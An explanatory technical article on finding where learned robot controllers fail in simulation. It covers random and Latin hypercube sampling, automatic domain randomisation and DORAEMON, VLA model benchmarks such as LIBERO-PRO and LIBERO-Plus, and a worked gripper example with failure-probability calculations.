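# Automatic domain randomisation and automated boundary search for finding where learned controllers fail

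## Learned controllers, simulated tests and failure regions

A controller, or policy, is a program that turns a machine's observations into actions, such as camera images into steering commands. Engineers write some controllers by hand, as rules and equations, while a learned controller gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network until the machine does its task well. Anyone using a learned controller in a car or on a robot arm needs to know under which conditions it fails. A simulator makes these conditions easier to find, because a tester can set the friction of a surface or the mass of an object and run the controller thousands of times without breaking anything.

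Test conditions are hard to choose because a dozen adjustable quantities with ten settings each make a trillion combinations, and failures may occur in only a tiny fraction of them. Random sampling is the simplest way to choose. Automatic domain randomisation widens or narrows the sampling ranges according to measured performance at their edges. Other methods search for the boundary between success and failure, or directly for rare and varied failures.

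### Why the failures do not show in the code

An engineer can check how a hand-written controller handles slippery objects by reading the rule for them in its code. A learned controller has no such rule, because its code is a short series of multiplications and additions, and everything specific to the task is stored in its weights.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes a conventional certification process in which designers derive detailed requirements from general ones and can trace each detail back to the reason for it. Training breaks this traceability because the thousands of resulting weights, which do basic arithmetic, do not correspond to any written requirement. The usual analysis of failure modes is also harder, because engineers may be unable to identify anomalous behaviour in advance. The FAA names extensive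 stress testing as a possible answer.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification under every allowed condition, would be better than testing wherever it is feasible. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The control networks in their competition are small: one in a quadrotor stability benchmark has 275 weights, one for aircraft collision avoidance has about 13,000, and one that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images has about 203,000. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, but its benchmark only checks whether small changes to the pixels of a given picture can alter its label, a much narrower question than whether a robot will drop what it is holding. In the quadrotor benchmark,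 the proposers also replaced the equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, so a successful proof applies to the approximation rather than the original equations.

Real-world testing, by contrast, needs no model, but it is slow. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, cite an estimate that a driving system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles before testers could show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than the average human driver.

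The remaining option is black-box testing in simulation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The tester only supplies inputs and watches the outputs. Hand-written controllers can also be black boxes in this sense, so researchers often try out their search methods on them. One failing run proves that the controller can fail in the simulator, but no number of passing runs can rule out failure under untried conditions.

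### Episodes, parameters and scores

An episode is one simulated run, such as one attempt to lift a box. Before each episode, the tester sets the values of d simulator parameters, written as a vector ξ = (ξ₁, …, ξ_d). The parameter space is the set of all vectors that the test may use. Zhong and colleagues adopt two terms from driving research: a "logical scenario" gives ranges for the parameters (the car drives at between 10 and 20 metres per second), and a "concrete scenario" gives exact values (it drives at 15 metres per second).

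The tester also chooses the dimensions of the search space. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) notes that weather in the driving simulator CARLA can be represented by ten separate parameters or by a single one that selects a preset, such as a rainy sunset. Using the single parameter makes the search far easier but excludes any weather that has no preset.

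Some conditions, like gusts of wind, change during an episode. Corso and colleagues therefore let the tester choose a disturbance at every time step. Each test input is then a whole trajectory of disturbances, and the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Domain randomisation usually uses a simpler input, a vector that stays fixed throughout the episode, although Muratore, Ramos and colleagues remark in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that the practice has no rigorous theoretical justification.

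When the episode ends, the simulator returns a performance score J(ξ), such as the closest distance between two aircraft, or 1 for a completed task and 0 for an incomplete one. The controller fails when J(ξ) < c, where c is a chosen threshold. Graded scores are useful even if only passing or failing matters in the end, because a search can follow a shrinking miss distance towards worse conditions, whereas a pass-or-fail score gives it no direction until it finds a failure.

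If the same settings always produce the same result, the failure region is the set

F = {ξ : J(ξ) < c},

and the performance boundary is where a small change in ξ produces a large change in performance, such as from success to failure. One practical way to pin the boundary down is to bracket it. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) does so with pairs of vehicle states: from one, the driving model manages to keep the car in its lane for a minimum time, and from the other it does not.

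Often the same settings do not produce the same result, because of sensor noise or a random starting position. The useful quantity is then f(ξ), the probability that an episode at ξ ends in failure. The tester chooses a tolerable failure rate r, the failure region becomes

F_r = {ξ : f(ξ) > r},

and the boundary becomes the set where f(ξ) = r. The repeatable case fits the same definition, with f equal to 0 or 1 everywhere.

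The choice of r deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) draws the boundary where its fitted model predicts a failure probability of 0.5. That is sensible for a system that always passes or always fails at a given point, since the model is undecided at 0.5. For a system with random outcomes, it would count a controller that drops four boxes in ten as a success. Where f climbs slowly, say from 2% to 20% over the whole range of friction, the 5% and 15% boundaries lie far apart and neither marks a sharp change in the failure rate. Sampling error makes the boundary less certain still. With 100 episodes at a point whose true failure rate is 10%, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so settings near the boundary can land on the wrong side of it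 by chance.

### Three tasks for a test

Corso and colleagues sort black-box testing into three tasks. Two of them need an operating distribution p(ξ), which states how often each condition occurs where the controller will work. In the notation above, and for fixed parameter vectors, the tasks are these:

- Falsification: find any ξ at which the controller fails.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all failing ξ, find the one with the largest p(ξ).
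- Failure probability estimation: compute P_fail, the average of f(ξ) when conditions occur as often as p(ξ) states, or ∫ f(ξ) p(ξ) dξ.

Falsification suits a developer who wants something to fix this week. It can also produce unrealistic counterexamples, such as a load that no customer will ever ship, and the second task is largely meant to filter those out. The third task, estimating the probability of failure, produces the number that a certifying authority would want. It takes the most computation of the three when failures are rare, so testers use importance sampling, which draws failures more often than they occur and corrects the estimate accordingly. Moss and colleagues argue that a good solution to the third task also solves the other two, because estimating the probability means collecting failures together with their likelihoods.

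The second and third tasks depend on p(ξ), which is often a guess. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. They assumed that approach angles follow a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and they note that historical flight data could supply a more accurate model. A different assumption would have given the same network a different failure probability.

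None of the three tasks asks for a map of the failure region. An operator who wants to know which loads to keep away from a robot needs one all the same, and Moss and colleagues do list the characterisation of all failure regions among their goals. Progress towards a map calls for a measure of coverage, meaning the share of a failure region, of its boundary or of a set of failure modes that the test has reached. (A failure mode is a group of failures with a common pattern or cause.)

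### Domain randomisation, from training to testing

Domain randomisation, which draws simulator parameters at random from set ranges, began as a way to train controllers. Simulators get friction, delays and camera images slightly wrong, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap. A policy trained in one fixed simulation tends to exploit those errors and then fail on hardware. Randomisation as a remedy predates deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to Nick Jakobi, who in 1995 added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during learning and achieved arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot.

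Domain randomisation took its modern form around 2017, when researchers began to vary simulator parameters on a large scale. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, randomised textures, lights and camera positions in crude rendered images, on the hypothesis that with enough variety the real world would look like "just another variation". Their network, an object detector rather than a full controller, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average without having trained on the real scene. Antonova, Cruciani and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Pivoting Task*, randomised physics while training a policy to swing a tool, held between a gripper's two fingers, to a chosen angle. The simulator varied friction by 10% and added delays of up to 10%, and the policy then worked on a real Baxter robot.

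In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters. These included the mass of each link in the arm (from 0.25 to 4 times its default) and the friction of the puck (from 0.1 to 5).

This kind of training adjusts the policy to maximise the average of J(ξ) over random draws of ξ. To turn it into a test, one only has to freeze the weights, keep drawing ξ from the ranges, and record which draws fail. Peng and colleagues did this with 100 simulated episodes for each learned policy. A policy with memory succeeded in 91% of them, and in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm. A simpler policy trained without randomisation succeeded in 51% of its simulated episodes and none of its 10 real trials. The simulated test ranked the two policies correctly but greatly overestimated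 the weaker one's success on the real arm. It also did not show where the failures lie. A 9% failure rate across a 95-dimensional box could come from one bad corner or from failures scattered thinly throughout.

The choice of test ranges can determine how often a controller appears to fail. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tests learned policies at default settings, then in a box of values around the defaults, then in "extreme" boxes at the corners of that box. The paper uses ranges chosen by hand so that a policy with default training would struggle in the middle set and fail in the extreme one. This allows a fair comparison between training methods, but the results can't be used to estimate how common failure is in use, because the ranges were based on the policy's weaknesses and not on the distribution of operating conditions.

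### The gripper example

An invented example with a known answer illustrates these definitions. A learned controller runs a robot gripper that picks up boxes. The tester can vary the box's friction x, where 0 is the most slippery surface and 1 the least, and its weight, or load, y. Both range from 0 to 1, so the parameter space is a square of area 1. The same settings always give the same result.

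The controller fails in two places. In region A, the box is too heavy for the available friction. The region contains every point where y > x + 0.5, a triangle that takes up 12.5% of the square parameter space. Pocket B is a square of side 0.02 centred on x = 0.8, y = 0.3, and takes up 0.04% of the space. An engineer would expect A before running any episodes but would have no reason to look at B, because the box there is light and the surface offers plenty of friction. B is about 0.7 away from the nearest point of A.

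If every combination of friction and load is equally common in use, the gripper fails 12.54% of the time, and B accounts for about one failure in 314. If three-quarters of use is instead spread evenly over the square where x runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and y from 0.2 to 0.4, and the rest evenly over the whole space, the failure probability drops to about 3.9%, but B's share of the failures rises to one in five. The most likely failing conditions are now in B, where each setting is 76 times as common as a setting in A. Any point in A would still count as a success for falsification.

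Coverage depends just as much on how it is measured. A test that maps A perfectly and misses B covers 99.7% of the failure region by area, about 90% of the boundary by length, and one of the two failure modes.

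## Testing by random sampling of simulator parameters

The simplest way to look for regions like A and B is random sampling. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) used it in *FATE-VLA* as a baseline for a more elaborate search. They tested four vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are learned robot controllers built on large pretrained models that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions.

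### The steps of a randomised test

The tester first decides what to vary. Kanwal and colleagues varied which of seven objects was on the table, along with its position and orientation. They did not vary the lighting, so their tests could not find failures that occur only in dim light. Driving tests have many more parameters to choose from. Zhong and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts these into five layers, from the road surface up to other road users and the weather, and it works well enough as a checklist.

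Random sampling requires a range and a distribution for each parameter. Kanwal and colleagues drew the position of the object to be grasped at random from a rectangle in the simulated workspace. They tested each model in ten runs of 200 scenes and counted a success when the arm grasped and lifted the object. GR00T-N1.6 failed in 35.6% of scenes, EO-1 in 36.7%, π0 in 54.0% and OpenVLA in 95.3%.

The last step is to sort the failures. Some are not the controller's fault, such as when an object lies beyond the arm's reach. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, guarded against impossible conditions by checking that each one had been solved by either one of the models under test or a controller that knew the altered settings. The tester groups the remaining failures by object, by place or by what the arm did. When failures were grouped by object, the random draws of Kanwal and colleagues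 had high coverage, with each model failing at least once on an average of 96% or more of the seven objects.

### Uniform, near-default and Latin hypercube sampling

Uniform sampling is equally likely to pick any value in a range. Near-default sampling draws from a bell curve around the usual settings, as Moss and colleagues did with approach angles, so most episodes run under conditions the tester believes are common.

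Latin hypercube sampling spreads the draws more evenly. For n draws, the tester cuts each parameter's range into n equal slices, then combines slices from different parameters at random so that every slice of every parameter holds exactly one draw. This helps when a failure depends on a single parameter. If a controller fails in a particular 1% of the friction range, 200 Latin hypercube draws always include at least one failure, whereas 200 uniform draws miss the failures 13% of the time.

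It does much less for failures that need a combination. In the gripper example, 1,000 Latin hypercube draws always put exactly 20 boxes in pocket B's narrow band of friction, but the loads of those 20 boxes are still a matter of luck. The chances of missing each region work out as follows, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the bell curves:

| 1,000 draws | Chance of missing A | Chance of missing B |
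|---|---|---|
| Uniform | practically 0% | 67.0% |
| Latin hypercube | practically 0% | 66.5% |
| Bell curve around x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | 82% | 99% |
| Bell curve around x = 0.8, y = 0.3 | practically 100% | under 0.2% |

Near-default sampling is either the best or the worst of these methods, depending on where the defaults are. Kanwal and colleagues also tried adaptive random testing, which spreads draws out by generating several candidate scenes and running the one farthest from all earlier scenes. It raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points over plain random draws. That is about what one would expect, since evenly spread draws still land in a failure region roughly in proportion to its size.

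The ranges matter more than the sampling scheme. If the gripper's tester caps the load at y = 0.5 because the catalogue lists nothing heavier, the test excludes region A, and the chance that 1,000 uniform draws miss B drops from 67% to 45%. Doubling both original ranges instead would include conditions that nobody has tried, but only one draw in 10,000 would then land in B.

### How many draws are enough

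If a failure region has probability p under the sampling distribution, and the controller always fails inside it, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For B, p is 0.0004, which gives the 67% in the table. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires (1 − p)ⁿ to fall to 0.05, which takes about 7,490 draws for B and 23 for A.

The same formula gives a bound when a test ends without any failure, as random runs of a commercial truck planner did. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

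p ≈ 3/n.

If a controller completes n randomly sampled episodes without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a controller with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For 1,000 episodes, the bound is about 0.3%.

That bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose the gripper's operator bans every load in region A, and the tester draws 1,000 fresh conditions uniformly from the rest. The gripper has a 63% chance of passing them all, in which case the tester would report a failure rate below 0.3%. But if three-quarters of use falls in the small square around B, as in the second version of the example, the gripper will drop about 0.8% of the boxes it may still lift.

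Random testing becomes impractical when a failure requires a rare combination of parameter values. If each of k independent, uniformly drawn parameters must lie in one particular tenth of its range, the probability of failure is 10⁻ᵏ per draw. Finding such a failure with 95% confidence takes about 300 draws for k = 2, about 30,000 for k = 4, and about 3 million for k = 6. The number of other parameters doesn't affect these figures, so a failure that depends on only one or two of a hundred parameters is still easy to find.

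### What perturbed tests found in VLA models

Kanwal and colleagues needed only a few hundred draws because VLA models' failures are not rare, at least outside the training conditions. The clearest evidence comes from variants of LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does 40 tabletop tasks, in four suites of ten, after training on 50 human demonstrations of each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with the objects shifted too little for a viewer to notice. This is a very narrow form of near-default sampling, and learned models routinely succeed in more than 90% of the tests.

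LIBERO-PRO changes one factor at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested three learned models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, for 50 episodes per task. On the benchmark's leaderboard, as reproduced in *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026), all three succeed in 79% to 98% of episodes when only appearance or wording changes. When objects swap positions, OpenVLA and π0 score zero in all four suites, and π0.5 scores between 8% and 38%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to memorised motions. When they removed the target object, the arm still closed on the empty spot, and replacing the instruction with random letters hardly altered its path.

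The position test is not a random draw, because it swaps fixed pairs of objects and has no setting for distance. LIBERO-PRO also includes a less-used set of files that shift the target object by measured amounts. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on these along with their own learned controller, RageVLA, whose training data placed the objects at random all over the table. Each success rate below comes from 200 episodes with the object shifted along one axis of the table:

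| Shift | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

This table comes closer to a map of where the controllers fail than a single score does. If a 50% failure rate is tolerable, the performance boundary of π0.5 lies between 14 and 21 cm along this line. If only 10% is tolerable, it lies between 7 and 14 cm. The last row needs correcting because at 35 cm the object starts out of reach in half of the episodes. RageVLA succeeds in 83% of the feasible episodes, and π0.5 in none.

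Some of the worst scores on LIBERO-PRO came from a fault in the test. When the released code changed a task, it still gave the policy the original instruction but judged it on the new goal. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) corrected this, and π0.5 scored between 11% and 53% on the changed tasks, where the leaderboard has 0% or 1%. The remaining low scores look genuine, because a hand-written program given the true object positions solved 90 of 100 episodes in the suite where π0.5 scored 11%. The newer learned model GR00T-N1.7 still scored no more than 2.2% in any suite when objects swapped places.

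Chen and colleagues also sorted failures by hand, labelling 381 episodes in which π0.5 faced altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of them, the arm carried out a motion from its training: the original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture of the two. The motion was incoherent in only 4%. They altered nine scenes in this set further by putting a different object in the target's usual place and moving that object by 10 cm. All nine times, the arm followed the wrong object to its new position and picked it up. This suggests that many of the separate failures share one failure mode, which success rates alone would not have revealed.

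*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies more conditions: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Fei and colleagues tested ten learned models. The success rate of π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% from a different camera viewpoint and to 6.6% from a different starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2% under the same two changes but kept 92.4% with new backgrounds. Fei and colleagues call the perturbations modest, which is debatable because the camera may be twice as far away as usual.

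Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate test conditions for LIBERO-Plus, discarded those that all or most of their models solved, and rebalanced the rest to produce a benchmark of 10,030. So the total score is useful for comparing models, but it is not a failure rate in the sense of the previous section. Scores have risen quickly. *Is Success All You Need? (2026)* cites 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt. VLANeXt's designers chose its architecture partly by its LIBERO-Plus score. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a version of ABot-M0 passes 96.75% of standard LIBERO and 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus without extra training.

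The improvement may not extend beyond the parameters in the benchmark. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 perturbed demonstrations, its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The demonstrations did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success when that pose changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Cui and colleagues later tested the checkpoint trained on these perturbations against changes to the robot's hardware. It did better than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when the main camera moved, turned or had a different field of view, but was at most 2 percentage points better under any of the other eight changes, including a miscalibrated arm.

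### The shape of the failure region

Cui and colleagues ran 881,500 episodes on nine learned models, varying eleven hardware properties at five levels of severity. Average success fell from 93.2% on the default setup to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Each episode changed only one property, so the test did not cover combinations of changes.

In the gripper example, a tester who starts from x = 0.5, y = 0.5 and varies friction alone, then load alone, never sees a failure, even though the gripper fails in an eighth of the square.

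Real controllers also have trouble with combined perturbations. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under six perturbations, singly and in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each. If two perturbations act independently, their effects should multiply. For example, if one leaves 60% of normal success and the other leaves 75%, both together should leave 45%. Success under pairs was consistently lower than this rule predicts, so estimates based only on single perturbations are too optimistic.

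Drawing all parameters at once does reach the combinations, and it measures the overall failure rate equally well in any number of dimensions. With 1,000 uniform draws, the standard error on the gripper's 12.5% is about one percentage point, and it would be the same for a controller with 50 parameters and the same failure rate. Mapping the shape of the region, however, takes far more draws as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, 1,000 draws lie roughly 0.03 of the range apart, close enough to sketch the edge of A. In ten dimensions they lie about half the range apart, and matching the two-dimensional spacing would take around 10¹⁵ draws.

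Random outcomes add another difficulty. *RoboSeed* uses one episode per LIBERO-Plus condition, which is an efficient way to estimate an average, but a single failure doesn't show whether the controller always fails in that condition or fails one time in five. Repeating each condition would show this, but it leaves fewer episodes for trying other conditions, and most of the repeats go to conditions where the outcome was never in doubt. Of 1,000 uniform draws in the gripper's square, only about 14 land within 0.01 of the edge of A.

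## Automatic domain randomisation and the limits it finds

Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) runs its test episodes at the edges of the current parameter ranges instead of spreading them over the whole parameter space, and moves each edge outwards as long as the controller performs well enough there. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced the method in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They were training a controller for a five-fingered robot hand and wanted to stop setting the range of every simulator parameter manually.

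### The algorithm

ADR stores two numbers for each parameter ξᵢ, a lower edge φᵢᴸ and an upper edge φᵢᴴ. It works like this:

1. Start from a single environment. Both edges of every parameter equal the value measured on the real machine, so every range has zero width.
2. Pick one parameter at random, then pick its lower or upper edge with equal probability. Fix the parameter at that edge.
3. Draw every other parameter uniformly from its current range.
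4. Run an episode and add its score to a list for that edge.
5. Once the list holds m scores, take their average and empty the list.
6. If the average is at least t_H, move the edge outwards by a step Δ. If it is at most t_L, move the edge inwards by Δ. Otherwise leave it alone.
7. Go back to step 2.

Training also needs ordinary episodes, in which every parameter is drawn from its current range. Before each episode, the program chooses an edge test with probability p_b (the boundary sampling probability) and an ordinary episode otherwise.

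In OpenAI's simpler task, the hand turns a block to one random orientation after another. The score is the number of orientations the hand reaches before it drops the block or gets stuck, up to 50. Akkaya and colleagues set t_H to 20, t_L to 10, m to 240, Δ to 0.02 and p_b to 0.5. They also trained the policy on the edge episodes so as not to waste them.

The step of 0.02 is on an abstract scale. The block's size, for example, is its default size times e^(0.15ξ), where ξ is the value on that scale, so one step changes the size by 0.3%. No edge could go beyond 4.0, so an edge that stops there has not necessarily reached the policy's limit.

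Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall width of the ranges by their entropy,

H = (1/d) Σᵢ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ),

which is the average logarithm of the d range widths. The unit is nats per dimension, a nat being the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. The entropy is 0 if every range has width 1, and making every range 10% wider adds about 0.1.

By the end of training on the block, the ranges ran from 4.6 to 6.4 cm for its size, from 23 to 179 grams for its mass, and from 6 to 14 m/s² for gravity. Policies learned faster when ADR widened the ranges gradually than when the researchers trained new policies from scratch on ranges ADR had already found. The new policies learned slowest on the widest ranges.

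### Freezing the policy

During training, an edge can move because the policy has improved since the last batch of episodes. If the tester freezes the weights, ADR becomes a test, because the edges then depend only on what the policy can already tolerate. The tester no longer needs ordinary training episodes, so p_b can be 1. Each edge moves until its average score falls between t_L and t_H, or until it reaches the end of the parameter space.

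Akkaya and colleagues used ADR this way on a policy they had trained with manually chosen ranges, so that they could compare it with policies trained by ADR. The ranges stopped changing at an entropy of −0.348, which the researchers call an upper bound on the entropy of the manual randomisation, presumably because a policy may tolerate more randomisation than it was trained with.

They then ran each policy for 500 simulated episodes and 10 trials on the real hand. All the policies are learned, and the scores are mean numbers of successes out of 50:

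| Policy | Entropy (nats per dimension) | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Manual ranges | −0.348 (frozen policy) | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated episodes used manually chosen ranges that only the manual policy had trained on. The large ADR policy trained for as long as the manual one and scored slightly lower in simulation, but reached almost five times as many orientations on the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the manual policy's poor results on the hand to changes in the hand and the simulator after they tuned the ranges. An older policy that had averaged 18.8 orientations on the hand averaged only 4.0 when they retested it.

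Ranking the six policies by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by their results on the real hand, whereas ranking them by simulated success puts the manual policy third. This is the best evidence that the ranges ADR finds for a frozen policy provide useful information about it, but the evidence is weak. With 10 trials each, the three weakest policies are statistically indistinguishable. Only the manual policy's entropy comes from running ADR on a frozen policy. The small, medium and large policies are also snapshots of a single training run, so longer training could explain both their wider ranges and their better results.

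The policies rank in the same order on the Rubik's cube, again with 10 trials per policy. The manual policy had an entropy of −0.569 when frozen and averaged 1.8 successful moves. The best ADR policy had an entropy of 0.479 and averaged 26.8. In two of its ten trials, it completed a full scramble of 43 moves, which is as hard as solving the cube.

On the block task, the best ADR policy has an entropy 0.74 nats per dimension higher than the manual one, which means that its typical range is about twice as wide. If 20 parameters vary, the volume of its ranges is nearly three million times larger. Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) point out in *DeXtreme* that entropy doesn't account for difficulty. A wide range for a harmless parameter adds as much entropy as a wide range for one that makes the robot drop things.

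### The gripper's ranges

Suppose a tester runs ADR on the frozen gripper controller from the earlier example, starting at friction x = 0.5 and load y = 0.5. An episode scores 1 for a successful lift and 0 for a failure. The settings are t_H = 0.9, t_L = 0.8, m = 240 and Δ = 0.02, and all four edges move outward at the same pace.

The lower friction edge and the upper load edge get stuck first, at about 0.22 and 0.78, where a tenth of the episodes on each edge fall in region A. The other two edges carry on to the ends of the parameter space. This makes the stuck edges longer and lowers the share of their episodes that fail, so they move out a little more. They stop at x = a and y = 1 − a. On the upper load edge, the gripper fails wherever x is below 0.5 − a, which is a stretch of 0.5 − 2a out of a total length of 1 − a. Setting

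(0.5 − 2a) / (1 − a) = 0.1

gives a ≈ 0.21. The final ranges are x from 0.21 to 1 and y from 0 to 0.79.

This rectangle leaves out 29% of the conditions that the gripper handles and touches only 16% of region A's boundary by length. An operator who treated it as the safe range would reject every box with friction below 0.21, however light. Separate ranges for friction and load can't represent the true limit, which is a slanted line because the gripper can handle more load when there is more friction.

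The outcome also depends on which edges grow first. Handa and colleagues report this as a weakness of ADR in general: it ignores how parameters interact, and it may miss how far the policy could go on any one of them. The gripper shows how large the effect can be. If load grows to its full range before friction moves, and friction then grows upwards before it grows downwards, the edges stop in a quite different place. The table also gives the reverse case, in which friction grows first:

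| Order of growth | Friction range | Load range | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.21 to 1 | 0 to 0.79 | −0.24 |
| Load first | 0.40 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.26 |
| Friction first | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.60 | −0.26 |

For the same frozen controller, the test can end with ranges whose heaviest load is 0.60, 0.79 or 1. All three results are stable because every edge scores above t_L and moving an edge further out cannot raise its score above t_H. Their entropies are almost equal, so entropy alone would not distinguish them.

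Averaging can also hide failures. The even rectangle contains a corner of region A, where the gripper always fails, because successes along the rest of the edge offset those failures in the average. OpenAI's thresholds allow much more frequent failure. If the hand reached all 50 orientations in 40% of episodes and dropped the block immediately in the other 60%, its average would be 20 and the range would widen.

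Pocket B is also inside the rectangle. Every ADR episode lies on the edge of the current ranges, so the test can only find B while an edge is passing through it. The lower load edge passes y = 0.3 too early to reach B, when the friction range still ends at 0.7. The upper friction edge lands on x = 0.80, and about 8 of the 240 episodes there fail. The average success rate is still almost 97%, so the edge moves on and does not return. If the step had been 0.04, the edge would have jumped from 0.78 to 0.82 without testing B.

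The pocket would need to be nearly three times as tall to stop the edge from advancing. With more parameters, the pocket is even easier to miss. A failure that also requires two other parameters to lie in particular tenths of their ranges lowers the edge's average by only one percentage point.

ADR normally keeps only the average result across episodes, so an easy way to fix part of this problem is to save the parameters of every failed episode. The eight failures in B all have loads close to 0.3, and a tester who plotted them would probably notice the pattern.

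### What the test costs

The four edges of the gripper's rectangle take 79 steps in total, or about 19,000 episodes, not counting repeated tests of edges that are stuck. That is a lot for two parameters, and about two and a half times as many episodes as uniform sampling needs for a 95% chance of hitting B.

ADR seems to compare better with random sampling as the number of parameters grows. With ten parameters, moving all 20 edges from the middle of the parameter space to its ends takes 25 steps per edge, or 120,000 episodes in total, while a dense map would need about 10¹⁵ random draws. ADR needs far fewer episodes because it produces only 20 numbers instead of a dense map.

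Those numbers are also slightly optimistic. At a true success rate of 90%, the average of 240 episodes has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. ADR keeps retesting an edge that is stuck, so eventually a lucky batch pushes it outwards. The edge moves back only if a batch's average falls to t_L. A tester can reduce this drift by using larger batches or moving the two thresholds closer together.

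### Changing how the ranges grow

Handa and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, adapted ADR to run thousands of simulations in parallel and trained a policy to turn a cube with a cheaper, four-fingered hand. Their version dedicates 40% of the simulations to edge tests, averages up to 256 scores per edge and uses a separate step size for each parameter. It widens a range when the average is above 20 successes and narrows it when the average is below 5. Since the gap between these thresholds is wider than OpenAI's, a range narrows only after a severe drop in performance, and more combinations of ranges count as stable.

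They also ran a separate copy of ADR on each of eight processors, partly to make up for the missing interactions between parameters. If the copies widen their parameter ranges in different orders, together they can cover more than one box could. In the gripper example, the load-first and friction-first rectangles together cover 95% of the conditions the gripper handles, compared with 71% for the even rectangle.

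Some ranges grew considerably. The range of the multiplier on the cube's friction widened from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60. The researchers kept the cube's mass between 0.4 and 1.6 times its default because the simulator could not change the mass during a run, so that range does not show a limit of the policy.

Handa and colleagues ran ten trials a day on the real hand over several days. The ADR policy's daily average was between 20.8 and 27.8 successes, compared with 10.0 to 14.8 for a policy with manually tuned ranges.

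Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, dropped the edge tests. They object that ADR spends half its training episodes at the edges and uses each one to update at most one edge. Their method, DORAEMON, searches for the distribution with the highest entropy under which the policy still succeeds with probability at least α. Each parameter has its own beta distribution, which covers a fixed range and can be flat or lean to one side.

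DORAEMON needs no extra test episodes because it estimates success under a new distribution q_new from K episodes already drawn from the old one, q_old:

Ĝ = (1/K) Σₖ sₖ · q_new(ξₖ) / q_old(ξₖ),

where sₖ is 1 if episode k succeeded and 0 if it failed. A success under conditions that the new distribution would produce twice as often therefore counts double. The estimate becomes unreliable if the two distributions differ too much, so the method limits how far each update can go. If estimated success drops below α, it searches nearby for a distribution with a higher success rate.

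Tiboni and colleagues compared DORAEMON with ADR on a task in which a robot arm pushes a box with an unknown centre of mass. They varied 17 parameters. When simulated episodes were drawn uniformly from the full parameter ranges, DORAEMON's policies succeeded in 66.6% of them and ADR's in 30.5%. On the real arm, with 30 trials each, the success rates were 60% and 26.7%. Training on the full ranges from the start produced no useful policies. DORAEMON also did better than ADR on six standard simulated tasks.

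Using success rates instead of average scores prevents a few disastrous episodes from distorting the result, but it doesn't solve the averaging problem because α applies to the whole distribution. Tiboni and colleagues use α = 0.5 in all their main experiments. The gripper succeeds in 87.5% of the square, so at that setting DORAEMON would expand the distribution to cover all of it and report no limit.

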